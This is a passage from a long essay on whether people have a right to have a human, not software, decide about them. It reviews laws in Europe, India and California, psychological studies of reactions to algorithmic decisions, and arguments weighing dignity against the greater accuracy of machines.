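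The same opinion encourages courts to develop software that warns them when a ruling departs from the usual standards. A judge who expects a warning about an unusually lenient sentence has a reason to choose a harsher one. The software can therefore influence sentences even though judges still decide them, and it discourages the kind of mercy that Pope Francis thought machines would exclude.

In India, Kerala's High Court adopted a stricter policy for the state's district courts in July 2025. According to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*, judges may not use AI to reach any finding or order "under any circumstances". An Italian judge could presumably use a program to assess the evidence before forming her own view, but a district judge in Kerala could not. The policy also tells courts to avoid cloud services such as ChatGPT unless a higher court has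 approved them, but this is to protect confidentiality. Gujarat's High Court has since become the second to adopt a policy, according to TaxGuru, an Indian legal website.

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft published for comment in June, would set national rules. It would let AI advise on a judgment or sentence, as long as a judge evaluated the question independently. But it would ban using AI to score people's risk of fleeing or reoffending, or to assess whether a witness is credible. Under these rules, Indian courts could not use a program like COMPAS, even for advice.

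The draft gives no separate reason for the ban, but its general principles warn against bias and unexplainable systems, both of which a better program might avoid. The ban doesn't rest on the objection that courts shouldn't detain free people for what they might do, because a judge could still refuse bail if she herself thought the defendant would flee. Elsewhere, the draft directs courts to presume in favour of adopting AI and requires anyone who refuses a tool to give written reasons.

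### Officials with discretion

Germany distinguishes between decisions that require judgement and those that don't. Under section 35a of the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* (reproduced by Lexmea), an authority may issue a decision entirely by machine only if legislation allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. An official has discretion when the law leaves them a choice, such as whether to ban a demonstration or just move it to another street. An official has a margin of appreciation when the courts largely defer to their judgement of whether a standard applies, as with an examiner's assessment of an oral exam.

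According to *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), few decisions meet these conditions in practice. It mentions vehicle registration and notices for the broadcasting fee. The fee is the same for every ordinary household, so an official would have nothing to weigh.

A parliamentary committee gave the reason for this limit in 2016. *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* (Ludwigs and Velling, 2023) quotes its view that exercising discretion and assessing the facts of an individual case both require a human act of will. German lawyers had argued about this since the 1950s. Some thought that every official decision needed a human will behind it, which would have made fully automated decisions impossible. Others replied that officials exercise their will when they choose to hand a procedure to a machine.

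That reply would satisfy the disability programme's director, who approved the software. Under Section 35a, it in effect holds for decisions without discretion but not for the rest. However, the committee was describing discretion, not what an official owes the person affected. Its claim is also open to doubt, because Moor would have said that a program able to weigh several options can decide among them.

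German law treats some breaches of the rule in a way that is hard to reconcile with the dignity argument. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that when an authority automates a non-discretionary decision without the required legislation, lawyers regard this as a procedural error, which may turn out to be irrelevant. Courts generally won't annul a decision for such an error if it obviously didn't change the result. In the matched case the error never changes the result, so the person affected might have no remedy. The law is stricter when a machine exercises discretion, and the decision may then be void.

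The woman with the spinal condition couldn't rely on section 35a, because benefits and tax each have a separate code with looser rules. Bavaria's 2022 general rules also drop the ban on automating discretionary decisions. They require authorities to check regularly that their systems are appropriate and objective, and to offer advice and hearings offline.

In practice, German authorities involve people in other ways. Ludwigs and Velling mention that officials handle refusals of favourable decisions, among other cases, which resembles the proposal to let software approve claims but never refuse them. Taxpayers can request an official in a special section of the tax return, which gives them a modest right to choose a human.

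Italy's law protects the woman better. Under Article 14, public authorities may use AI only to support their decisions, and the person who decides remains solely responsible. An Italian official would therefore have to decide her claim, while a German authority could leave it to software, even though both countries apply the same Article 22.

### Workers, patients and nuclear weapons

The Platform Work Directive addresses the problem that Uber's drivers took to court in Amsterdam. It requires "a human being" to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end the account of someone who works through an app. The rule covers self-employed drivers as well as employees, and it has none of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It also protects staff who oversee the algorithms from being dismissed for doing so, which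 should make them more willing to overrule an algorithm.

California's SB 1120 has applied to health insurers and the plans that manage patients' care since January 2025. Under the law, software may not deny, delay or change treatment as medically unnecessary. State senator Josh Becker, who sponsored the bill, argued that an algorithm can't fully understand a patient's history and needs. Insurers also may not use a tool that decides solely from data about a group, a practice close to what Susienka objects to in being judged on the basis of "people like me".

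California law isn't entirely clear on whether software may approve treatment. The ban mentions only denying, delaying and changing treatment, but the next sentence reserves every determination of medical necessity for a doctor or another qualified health professional. The narrower interpretation, which lets software approve treatment, seems more sensible, because having a doctor confirm each approval would gain insurers little and make patients wait longer.

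Italy also goes further in medicine. Article 7 of its law lets AI support prevention, diagnosis and the choice of treatment, but always leaves the decision to medical professionals. If the rule is taken literally, insulin pumps pose the same problem for it as for the Vatican's rule on treatment.

The decision to use nuclear weapons is the most serious in the table but has the weakest legal protection. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement and not a treaty, so it doesn't legally bind either country. It covers the decision to use the weapons but doesn't mention the systems that detect an attack or recommend a response. A president who has ten minutes to react to a computer's warning controls the launch but depends on the computer for nearly everything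 else.

Both leaders also stressed the risks of military AI. The obvious fear is that a machine will make a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The dignity argument adds little here, because a leader who orders a nuclear strike on a city can't consider any of its inhabitants individually. By that argument, a human decision would wrong them almost as much as a machine's would.

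### What do the reserved decisions have in common?

Seriousness seems to explain only some of the decisions that lawmakers reserve for humans. Starting a nuclear war and sending someone to prison are serious, and a driver who loses an account may lose most of her income. But Italy also requires a judge to decide a quarrel over a garden fence, while a German tax office may let software send a company a bill for millions. The platform directive requires a human to decide on a one-day suspension but not to set a driver's pay, though a year of pay set by an algorithm could easily cost her more.

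Irreversibility explains even less. A nuclear strike is the only decision in the table that nobody could even partly undo. Higher courts overturn judgments, platforms reopen accounts, and insurers sometimes pay for treatment they first refused, although too late for some patients. Yet governments haven't agreed to reserve for humans the decision to kill a soldier. Pope Leo's rule against entrusting irreversible decisions to machines therefore matches very little existing law.

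Duff's theory of punishment could justify only a small part of these rules. Moral blame would explain why a human judge must sentence a burglar, and perhaps why a person must dismiss a driver accused of fraud. But the Chinese and Italian rules also apply to divorces and contract disputes in which nobody has done anything wrong, and an insurer that refuses to pay for a scan isn't condemning the patient.

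Discretion fits better than the other three. It is the explicit test in Germany, and deciding whether a witness is honest or an operation is necessary also takes judgement. Discretion also explains an exception to the general rule about courts. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that German courts can issue payment orders by machine. At that stage the court doesn't examine whether the debt exists, and a debtor who objects gets ordinary proceedings. But discretion doesn't explain why Italy requires a judge to apply the law even when only one answer is possible, or why a platform needs a human to suspend a driver whose licence has expired.

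Most of the rules make more sense as protection for an existing office or profession. The law had already given sentencing to judges, treatment to doctors and the use of American nuclear weapons to the president, and the new rules prevent software from replacing them. The rules also exclude most people. A court clerk can't sentence anyone, however wise she is, and California had barred insurers' unqualified staff from refusing care on medical grounds long before SB 1120. The rules resemble religious ones about who may give a ruling. The platform directive, by contrast, requires only a human being, so it comes closest to a simple preference for people over machines.

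Protecting an office may still serve the person affected, because the officeholder has training, a duty to listen and often some independence. But a patient who wants a doctor only because doctors understand spines has no complaint once software can assess them equally well. A defender of the dignity argument has to return to recognition respect or answerability to show that she would still lose something.

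The official reasons rarely go that far. Recital 61 cites bias, error and opacity, and the reasons for the Californian law and the nuclear statement also largely concern mistakes. The Chinese and Kerala rules and Italy's article on public authorities are based on responsibility. All of these reasons are weak in the matched case. A state can also keep someone responsible without reserving the decision for a human, as Britain does with benefit claims.

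Some of these laws mention dignity, but not in the provisions that reserve decisions for humans. Article 11 of Italy's law forbids uses of AI at work that conflict with human dignity, but it doesn't require a human to make any decision, and the articles that do reserve decisions don't use the word. The recitals of the Platform Work Directive cite workers' right to conditions that respect their dignity as a reason for the directive as a whole. The constitution of Bremen, a German state, has declared since 1947 that "Man outranks technology and machines". Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer connect this with people's freedom not to deal with the authorities electronically, which gives people a choice but doesn't ban machines.

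Legislators may still care about dignity more than their stated reasons suggest. Members of a parliament who disagree about what dignity requires can agree that someone should be responsible, just as the drafters of the Universal Declaration could agree on a list of rights. But these laws are poor evidence that governments already accept the dignity argument, because they show only that many governments want humans to make certain decisions, for reasons that a critic of the argument could share.

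### Is there a human right to a human decision?

Shany argues that a new human right to a human decision is emerging. Unlike an ordinary legal right, a human right belongs to everyone, can't be taken away and creates duties for states, including a duty to protect people from companies. He thinks a new right is necessary because a right to a human decision is hard to derive from existing rights such as privacy or due process.

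His evidence is that similar rules have spread well beyond Europe. China's 2021 data-protection law lets people reject a solely automated decision that significantly affects them. An African Union convention with a similar right came into force in June 2023 after 15 states had joined. Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data-protection convention, also contains one, and by December 2023 it had 31 of the 38 ratifications it needed. Portugal, Spain and Italy have included the right in non-binding charters of digital or internet rights. *The right to human decision* likewise finds that most of the world's population lives under governments or unions that endorse some version of the right.

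Shany acknowledges that these rules don't all protect the same thing. Convention 108+, for example, protects people only from automated decisions made "without having his or her views taken into consideration", so an authority might comply by letting software read the woman's objections. He also concedes that lawmakers seldom claim that the right has broad support across nations, though he expected this to change. Many countries have adopted the right, but since he wrote, Britain has dropped its general restriction on automated decisions, and EU governments have agreed to loosen theirs for contracts.

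Elena Abrusci and Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott doubt that a new human right is needed. In *AI: we may not need a new human right*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2023) argues that data-protection, anti-discrimination and human-rights laws already protect people from harmful automated decisions, if governments enforce those laws. He adds that negotiating a new right would take time and money, that lawyers might need decades to settle its meaning, and that it's unclear whether the right would change how companies design their systems. He would rather require impact assessments, human supervision and complaints procedures, overseen by a well-funded body.

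This argument is persuasive for the harms he describes, such as an Amazon hiring algorithm that scored women below equally qualified men, and judges who unknowingly accept a program's mistakes. Existing law forbids such hiring discrimination, and a rejected applicant would benefit more from a regulator with enough staff than from another right that nobody enforces.

But in the matched case the software adds none of these harms. If the refusal still wrongs the woman, anti-discrimination law gives her no grounds for complaint, however well the state enforces it. So whether existing rights are enough depends on whether the dignity argument is correct. Shany's list of treaties can't show whether it is, because governments may have signed those treaties only to prevent errors.

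Existing human rights might offer more protection in court. The main treaties guarantee a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, and their drafters surely pictured human judges, although they didn't say so. International courts could interpret this as a right to a human judge without any new treaty. A human judge would then hear the woman if she challenged the refusal in court, but she would still have no right to have a human official decide her claim in the first place.

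## How do people react when a machine decides about them?

Lawmakers rarely object to machine decisions on grounds of dignity, but ordinary people often do, at least in experiments. They usually find a decision less acceptable, less fair and more dehumanising when a machine makes it, though the difference is large in some studies and tiny in others. Much of the difference comes from doubts about how well the machine has judged, which would not apply if it were known to judge as well as a human. Some people would rather have a machine decide.

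### Machines that make moral decisions

The best-known experiments are in Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). The two psychologists asked people in the United States and Canada to read about a decision and rate, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to make it. In one study of 240 people, those who read that a committee made parole decisions gave an average rating of 3.42, while those who read that a computer made them gave 1.80.

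That is a very large gap. Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by how much individual answers vary, was 1.61, and by convention 0.8 is already large. But the story mentioned the offender's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony, so participants had good reason to suspect that a computer would decide badly.

Bigman and Gray therefore ran further studies that told participants the outcome. In one, a car has hit a boy called Jason, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could cure him but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer system decides to operate, and Jason recovers. Participants still rated the decision as less acceptable when the computer made it (2.71 against 3.43, d = 0.62). In a version where Jason died, the gap was slightly larger.

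One success doesn't show that the computer would do as well with other patients. Bigman and Gray came closest to the matched case in a study where they told participants that the doctor and the computer both had a success rate of 75 per cent. Only 7 per cent chose the computer. When the computer's success rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was still 75, 72 per cent chose the computer, but more than a quarter kept the doctor. So most people preferred a human when this added no risk, and gave up that preference when it would have put the boy at much greater risk.

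However, the higher success rate did not affect acceptability ratings when each participant read about only the doctor or only the computer. People seem to take a machine's better record seriously mainly when they see it next to a human's. Someone who is refused benefits would normally see only one decision-maker, so she might resent the software even if it makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced.

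Participants also rated how well the decision-makers could think and feel. In the parole study, they rated the computer's capacity to feel at 1.20 out of 5 and the committee's at 3.70, and they also thought the computer was less able to think and plan. Both beliefs statistically explained part of the gap in acceptability. This resembles Susienka's view that software can't appreciate what is at stake for a person. But when Jason recovered, only the beliefs about thinking helped explain the gap. In another study, Bigman and Gray gave the computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions. Participants credited it with slightly more feeling but didn't find it significantly more acceptable, perhaps because an emotional machine unnerved them.

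All these participants judged who should make a decision about someone else, either Jason or a prisoner. The person affected by the decision may feel differently.

### Turning people into numbers

Newman, Fast and Harmon, in *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (2020), studied decisions about employees. They expected that people might welcome algorithms that removed a manager's prejudices, but suspected people would also feel that an algorithm left out whatever it couldn't count.

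In one experiment, 199 people read that a company was promoting or laying off half its staff, and that either managers or an algorithm had chosen which half. On a scale from 1 to 7, the managers' process averaged 4.92 for fairness and the algorithm's 4.21 (d = 0.50). The gap was about the same for promotions as for layoffs, so resentment at bad news doesn't explain it. Participants thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did. But they also thought it gave less weight to qualities such as leadership and attitude, and this belief helped explain why they considered it less fair.

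The next experiment involved 1,654 employees of a large private university, who read about a new way of deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. Because they knew their employer was planning changes, the proposal may have seemed more real than a story about a made-up company. They rated a human team at 3.52 and an algorithm at 3.35. The difference was statistically significant with so many participants, but it was very small (d = 0.11).

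Newman and colleagues also told some employees that the decision-maker considered numbers, such as hours worked, and told others that it considered qualities, such as potential for growth. Employees thought decisions based on numbers were less fair, whether a team or an algorithm made them, and this difference (d = 0.18) was larger than the one between humans and machines. They still distrusted the algorithm when told that it considered personal qualities. But they most disliked a narrow view of their work, which human managers can also take.

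A later experiment tested this complaint directly. 197 students imagined being an employee and learned that either a manager or an algorithm would review their sales, customer surveys and a video in which they explained the year's achievements. They then said how far they agreed with statements such as "this evaluation process would just reduce me to a number". They saw the algorithm as considerably more reductive (d = 0.75) and somewhat less fair (d = 0.39) than the manager, even though both used the same material.

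Newman and colleagues interpret this as a belief about accuracy, since the students thought the algorithm would lose information or fail to put it in context. On that reading, it supports Susienka's complaint about being judged as one of "people like me" less than it seems to. If the benefits agency could show the woman that its software had considered everything an official would have, an objection about accuracy would be much weaker.

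### Dignity and the feeling of being an object

Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, asked people directly about dignity. They collected 1,191 ratings from 478 North Americans, who imagined that a health professional or an AI app had made a decision about them. Some decisions were about whether to give them a kidney or a ventilator, and others were about whether they had an anxiety disorder, an eye disease or skin cancer. The researchers counted a diagnosis as the better result because it explained the patient's symptoms.

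Participants rated, from 1 to 5, the extent to which the decision-maker had treated them with dignity and respect. On a separate scale, they said whether it had dehumanised them, for example by treating them as an object. The table gives the averages.

| Imagined result | Dignity and respect, human | Dignity and respect, AI | Dehumanisation, human | Dehumanisation, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney or ventilator given | 3.55 | 3.37 | 2.62 | 3.31 |
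| Kidney or ventilator refused | 3.06 | 2.80 | 3.01 | 3.52 |
| Diagnosis made | 3.69 | 3.39 | 2.50 | 3.17 |
| No diagnosis made | 3.55 | 3.14 | 2.78 | 3.26 |

In decisions about kidneys and ventilators, the result affected people's sense of dignity more than the decision-maker did. A refusal lowered the dignity rating by about half a point whether a human or an AI made it, while the difference between human and AI was not statistically significant. One participant felt respected "because I got a good result". For diagnoses, the decision-maker mattered more, perhaps because people expect a doctor to examine them and take their symptoms seriously.

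The woman's disability claim is more like the kidney case than the skin cancer case, because an agency is deciding whether to give her something she needs. If she reacted as these participants did, the refusal itself would hurt her sense of dignity more than learning that software had made the decision.

The dehumanisation ratings followed a different pattern. People felt more dehumanised when the AI gave them a kidney or ventilator than when a human refused them one (3.31 against 3.01). This is the most direct evidence that people feel something like the wrong that the dignity argument describes, being handled as a thing, even when they get what they want.

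The two scales may disagree partly because some participants thought an app could neither respect nor insult them. One wrote, "AI has no feelings so there is no dignity or respect involved". Someone who believes this might give the app a middling score for respect and still agree that it treats patients as objects. The averages are also moderate, since 3 is the middle of the scale. A participant whom a human professional had refused also complained of being treated "as a number in an equation".

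### What narrows the gap?

In "Having Your Day in Robot Court" (2022), the legal scholars Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked whether people's sense of a fair trial depends on having a human judge. Participants rated legal proceedings that differed in whether a human or an AI decided the case, whether the party received a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision.

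Participants generally thought the human judges were fairer. But a hearing and an understandable decision each made the AI judge seem fairer, and participants considered some AI proceedings no less fair than human ones. The remaining advantage of human judges came more from a belief that they would be accurate and thorough than from a belief that they would understand the party's point of view. This is a problem for the view that litigants mainly want to address someone who can recognise a moral demand. It suggests that many care more about having their say and getting a careful decision, both of which software might provide.

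In the studies of promotions and successful operations, a favourable result made people happier with both humans and machines, but most of the difference between them remained. Limiting the machine to giving advice does more to narrow that difference. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's operation, 64 chose a doctor whom the computer advised, 32 a doctor alone and only 4 the computer. But it also matters who leads the process. In another experiment by Newman and colleagues, an algorithm set employees' bonuses and a human team could adjust them by up to 10 per cent. People rated processes led by an algorithm, with or without this adjustment, as less fair than those led by humans (d = 0.47).

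People can prefer an algorithm when they distrust the person who would otherwise decide. In "Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?" (2023), Florian Pethig and Julia Kroenke let unemployed women choose whether a person or an algorithm would evaluate their chances of finding work. The women were more likely to choose the algorithm when the person was a man than when the person was a woman. In a further study, the belief that the algorithm would be more objective helped to explain this. A claimant who expects contempt from an official has a similar reason to prefer software.

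More recent studies use language models, which can hold a conversation. In "Voice AI in Firms" (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel report a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. Some were interviewed by a human recruiter, some by an AI voice agent, and some could choose. Of those who could choose, 78 per cent picked the AI. Applicants whom the AI interviewed received 12 per cent more job offers and rated the experience about as highly as the others did. Because the applicants had real jobs at stake, the result is more informative than most answers to hypothetical scenarios. But human recruiters still made every hiring decision, so the study shows that many people don't mind being interviewed by a machine, not that they would let it judge them. Convenience may also explain part of the preference.

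"Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy" (Matan Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports a contrasting result from nine studies in which 6,282 people described emotional experiences and received sympathetic replies. A language model wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had. Those participants found the replies more supportive and felt better after reading them. The effect was largest when a reply expressed shared feeling or care.

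Doubts about accuracy can't easily explain this, since the AI wrote every reply. The participants valued the thought that someone cared, which helps explain why the woman might not want an apology from the benefits software, even a well-worded one. But sympathy is different from a ruling on a claim, and people may want sympathy from a friend without expecting it from an official.

### Choosing an agent for oneself

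People may react differently to an AI agent that works for them. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each considered nine tasks, each from a different area of life, such as travel or health, and said how much of the task an AI should do if it could do all of it. Respondents chose "the entire amount" in 15 per cent of cases and "none" in 16 per cent.

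Respondents were most willing to delegate travel and communication, and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support, where 32 per cent of answers were "none". On average, they trusted an AI agent working alone less than a human worker or a team of humans and AI. Many wanted the agent to do the work but leave the last step to them. One respondent would let it find times for an appointment but have it "ask for my approval before confirming".

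Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy. But people explicitly asked for approval, choice or a power to override in only about 9 per cent of the classifiable comments, while in 48 per cent they asked the AI to carry out the task itself. Others may have wanted a veto without thinking to mention it. The survey asked people about their own affairs, so it can't show whether they would accept a decision an agent made about them for a landlord or the state. Someone who is happy to let an agent book her flights may still want a human to decide whether she can keep her home.

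When a patient can no longer speak, an agent might both act for her and decide what happens to her. Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) explored this in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* with 15 people in Singapore aged 41 to 68, most of whom had experienced life-limiting illness themselves or in their families. The participants entered their values into a prototype agent built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. For each of five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, they said whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart. After each choice, the agent gave its own recommendation and reasons.

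Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (87 per cent). In nine of these, the agent had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, so it predicted their own choice in only 56 cases (about 75 per cent). In those nine, people may have realised on reflection that the agent's recommendation fitted their values better than their own choice, or they may have given way to a fluent explanation. Which explanation is right matters because a proxy is supposed to say what the patient wants, not change it.

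Even so, the participants had serious reasons for considering an AI proxy. Six could not name a person they trusted to decide for them. One of the six said she would prefer the agent to a doctor, and that it might be better than relatives "that want you to live no matter what". Another participant had panicked at his mother's deathbed and told the doctor the opposite of what she had wanted. A mother hoped an agent could spare her children the guilt of deciding.

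Others wanted a doctor or relative to remain responsible for the final decision. One volunteer trusted the agent because she had trained it, but wanted a human witness because the process felt "so cold when it's just me and the bot". A workshop with fifteen volunteers can't measure how common these views are, but it does show that a rule against letting AI make treatment decisions, such as the Vatican's, could go against the wishes of some of the patients it is meant to respect, especially those who have nobody else.

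### What can people's feelings show?

People can feel disrespected when nobody has wronged them. Some patients used to feel insulted when a female or black doctor treated them, but their feelings were no evidence of an indignity. People can also be wronged without feeling it, as a claimant might be if a charming chatbot unfairly refused her claim. So the recognition argument doesn't depend on survey results. If the claimant has a right to have a person consider her case, she has it whether or not she minds a machine deciding.

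Other versions of the dignity argument depend more on what people feel. Sparrow suggested that killing by machine may be disrespectful partly because so many people find it revolting. If something similar is true of civilian decisions, surveys are direct evidence about whether those decisions are disrespectful, and a change in public opinion could stop them from being so. Weizenbaum predicted that patients in a machine's care would come to see themselves as mere objects. The dehumanisation ratings partly fit his prediction, since people felt that the app treated them as things. But the participants had only imagined a single encounter, and nobody asked whether they thought less of themselves afterwards.

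Familiarity may change these attitudes. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task. Experience may reassure people, or those who like AI may just use it more. Even if the aversion disappeared within ten years, philosophers would still disagree about whether people had discovered that there was nothing to object to or had got used to being treated badly, as people often have.

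Still, the evidence matters to the argument. Its defenders say that the woman has a complaint, and ask readers to imagine being in her place and to notice that something is missing. If hardly anyone in her position noticed it, even after hearing the argument, the complaint would seem to belong to the philosophers rather than to her. The studies suggest that some people do notice something missing. People preferred the doctor to a machine with the same success rate, and felt dehumanised by an app that gave them a kidney. But much of the hostility to machines comes from a fear of mistakes, which doesn't support the dignity argument.

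A better test would involve people an agency had actually refused. Researchers could show them that the software agrees with experienced officials on every file, offer them a hearing and a clear explanation, and then ask whether they still wanted an official to decide and how many weeks they would wait for one. Some would probably wait, and others would take the software's answer and go ahead with their appeal. That disagreement is a reason to let people choose a human, which would serve both groups, before banning the software for everyone.

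## If the machine decides better, does insisting on a human put form above outcomes?

So far, the software in the benefits office has decided every claim exactly as experienced officials would. Suppose instead that it makes fewer mistakes than they do. Keeping the officials then harms the claimants whom an official will wrongly refuse and the software would have paid. Critics say that this sacrifices people to a formality (the outcome objection). They are right about any rule that requires a human to decide no matter how many more errors result. The objection is much weaker against a rule that lets claimants insist on a human for their own claims.

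### The case for the better decision-maker

In 2018, Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people choose which pipes to check, and they found far fewer defective ones, as Huq (2020) recounts in *A Right to a Human Decision*. Each wasted check presumably meant that a family with a bad pipe waited longer, and it would have been little comfort to them that a person had made the choice.

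The woman with the spinal condition could say much the same. If an official misreads her scan and refuses a claim that the software would have approved, she may lose her home. She will probably never find out that the software would have approved her claim, because nobody ran it.

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposes a contest to decide when software is good enough to judge. A program and ten average judges would write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts would grade them without knowing which ones the program wrote. If the program did at least as well as the average judge and was secure against hackers, Volokh would in principle let it decide cases. It wouldn't need to beat the best judges, because most litigants don't get one. He told an audience at Stanford that it was hard to justify preferring "judges who are proven to produce a worse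 work product", according to Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018).

Volokh thinks the contest can test for compassion too, since the panel could give marks for it. He argues that we need compassionate judgments, not compassionate judges. He regards a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to sound results, and admits that this is a form of utilitarianism about judging. A defender of the dignity argument will disagree with him there. The panel grades only the opinions, so it could give full marks for compassion to a letter that nobody meant. Volokh has shown that such a letter may be as good as a judge's, but that doesn't answer the woman's complaint that nobody had considered her.

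By contrast, Le Moli (2022) argues in *AI vs Human Dignity* that human dignity limits what states may delegate to AI, however well it performs, and that the law may therefore require human "underperformance". But her examples don't support so strong a conclusion, since in none of them does an accurate decision wrong someone because a machine made it. The examples include cameras in changing rooms, employers who demand health data, and an automated benefits system that shuts out people who can't use computers. A human guard who watched people undress would violate their dignity just as much, and a claimant who can't get into the system has suffered a bad outcome.

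### Huq's right to a better machine

Huq concludes that there is no general case for a right to a human decision, although his article's title suggests that he supports reserving decisions for humans. He considers whether humans are more accurate, whether people need a human in order to take part and give their reasons, whether machines fail to give reasons or to treat people as individuals, and whether automation harms society more widely. He thinks none of these concerns justifies the right.

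Huq particularly doubts that a human decision respects people more. In a large welfare system, a claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may simply dislike her. Huq suggests that an impersonal machine could protect her dignity better, and that the demand for human review may be "little more than an aesthetic preference". This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that officials are kind, but it does not adequately answer Susienka's argument, published six years later, that someone should take responsibility for the decision. A person can want that even if she dislikes dealing with officials.

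Huq also discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom an automated background check wrongly flagged when she applied for housing assistance. She was lucky that one conscientious person looked into it. But Huq points out that people who can reverse a machine's mistakes can also reverse its correct decisions. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, he imagines wealthy parents who appeal low grades that their children deserved. If enough of them succeed, the appeals add more errors than they remove.

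He would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The state would have to use sound data, meet professional standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his position as support for a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Such a right would have given Taylor limited help, because she would have had to claim that the system was badly made, not that it had got her case wrong.

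Huq makes one large exception for decisions that involve "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments", which he would not give to machines. Deciding how much pain a person should have to work through is arguably such a judgement, so he might leave the woman's claim to an official. But his reason is that machine learning can't make these judgements, at least in the foreseeable future. He was writing about tools that predict outcomes from past data, before language models could argue about ethics. Unlike Susienka's argument, his exception would no longer apply if machines came to make moral judgements well.

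### How much better are machines?

The best-known evidence concerns bail. American judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail a defendant before trial, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to make that prediction using cases from New York City.

The researchers couldn't compare the algorithm's record directly with the judges', because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if free. But cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers therefore took the people whom lenient judges had released and had the algorithm pick which of them to jail, until it had picked as many as a strict judge would have jailed. They could then compare the crimes of those left free by the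 algorithm with the crimes of those left free by strict judges.

In one simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. It could also reduce racial disparities at the same time. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to return to court, the risk that judges had to consider under New York law.

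This was a simulation, not a trial, and judges may have cared about things the algorithm didn't predict, as Kleinberg and colleagues recognised. A judge who releases a risky defendant because he has a small child at home hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Rambachan (2024) developed a test to separate prediction mistakes from differences in what judges value in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of New York City's judges made systematic mistakes about defendants' risk. Replacing judges with an algorithm where those mistakes occurred would improve on the existing system, but this doesn't show that an algorithm should replace all judges.

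Researchers have also disagreed about whether algorithms predict reoffending better than people. Dressel and Farid found in 2018 that untrained people did as well as an algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got the same result, but algorithms did better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants weren't told after each answer whether they were right, and judges rarely get such immediate feedback.

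Newer studies test whether language models can apply the law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The defendant deeply regretted the violence in some versions and had mocked the tribunal in others. His attitude was legally irrelevant, but the judges were more likely to rule for him when he was remorseful. GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent regardless of his character, as law students' decisions had in the same experiment.

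Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested AI models on a case that 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A woman had been badly hurt in a car her friend was driving, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied. Under Nebraska law she would receive $750,000 for pain and suffering, while Kansas capped such damages at $250,000. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time. The judges chose it 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

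The experiment may make the judges look worse than they were. In half the versions, the law was a flexible standard that left them some discretion, and Posner and Saran point out that a judge may depart from the law to do justice. But these judges didn't favour the more sympathetic party, so it's unclear what idea of justice they would have been following.

Older models did less well. The 2025 paper *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* tested some, including GPT-4.1, on the qualifying exam for a Polish appeals body and reported that they averaged under 40 per cent for legal reasoning. Human judging is also changing. Surveys suggest that most American federal judges now use AI tools in some way, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

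This makes it reasonable to assume, as the critics do, that a machine will probably make some important decisions more accurately than the people who make them now. But none of it measures how well software would decide disability claims.

### What would a loss of dignity have to be worth?

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year. Officials would get 8 per cent wrong and the software 5 per cent, which means 8,000 mistakes or 5,000. Let *h* be the harm that a mistake does, and *d* the loss of dignity that a claimant suffers when software decides. Every claimant suffers *d*, but only some suffer *h*. The total harm is 8,000*h* with officials and 5,000*h* + 100,000*d* with software, so the software does less harm when:

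100,000*d* < 3,000*h*, or *d* < 0.03*h*

Keeping the officials therefore makes sense only if having a machine decide is at least 3 per cent as bad as a wrong decision. If a wrong decision is as bad as losing 50 weeks' income, 3 per cent of that is a week and a half's income. A claimant who wouldn't give up that much to have an official decide should prefer the software.

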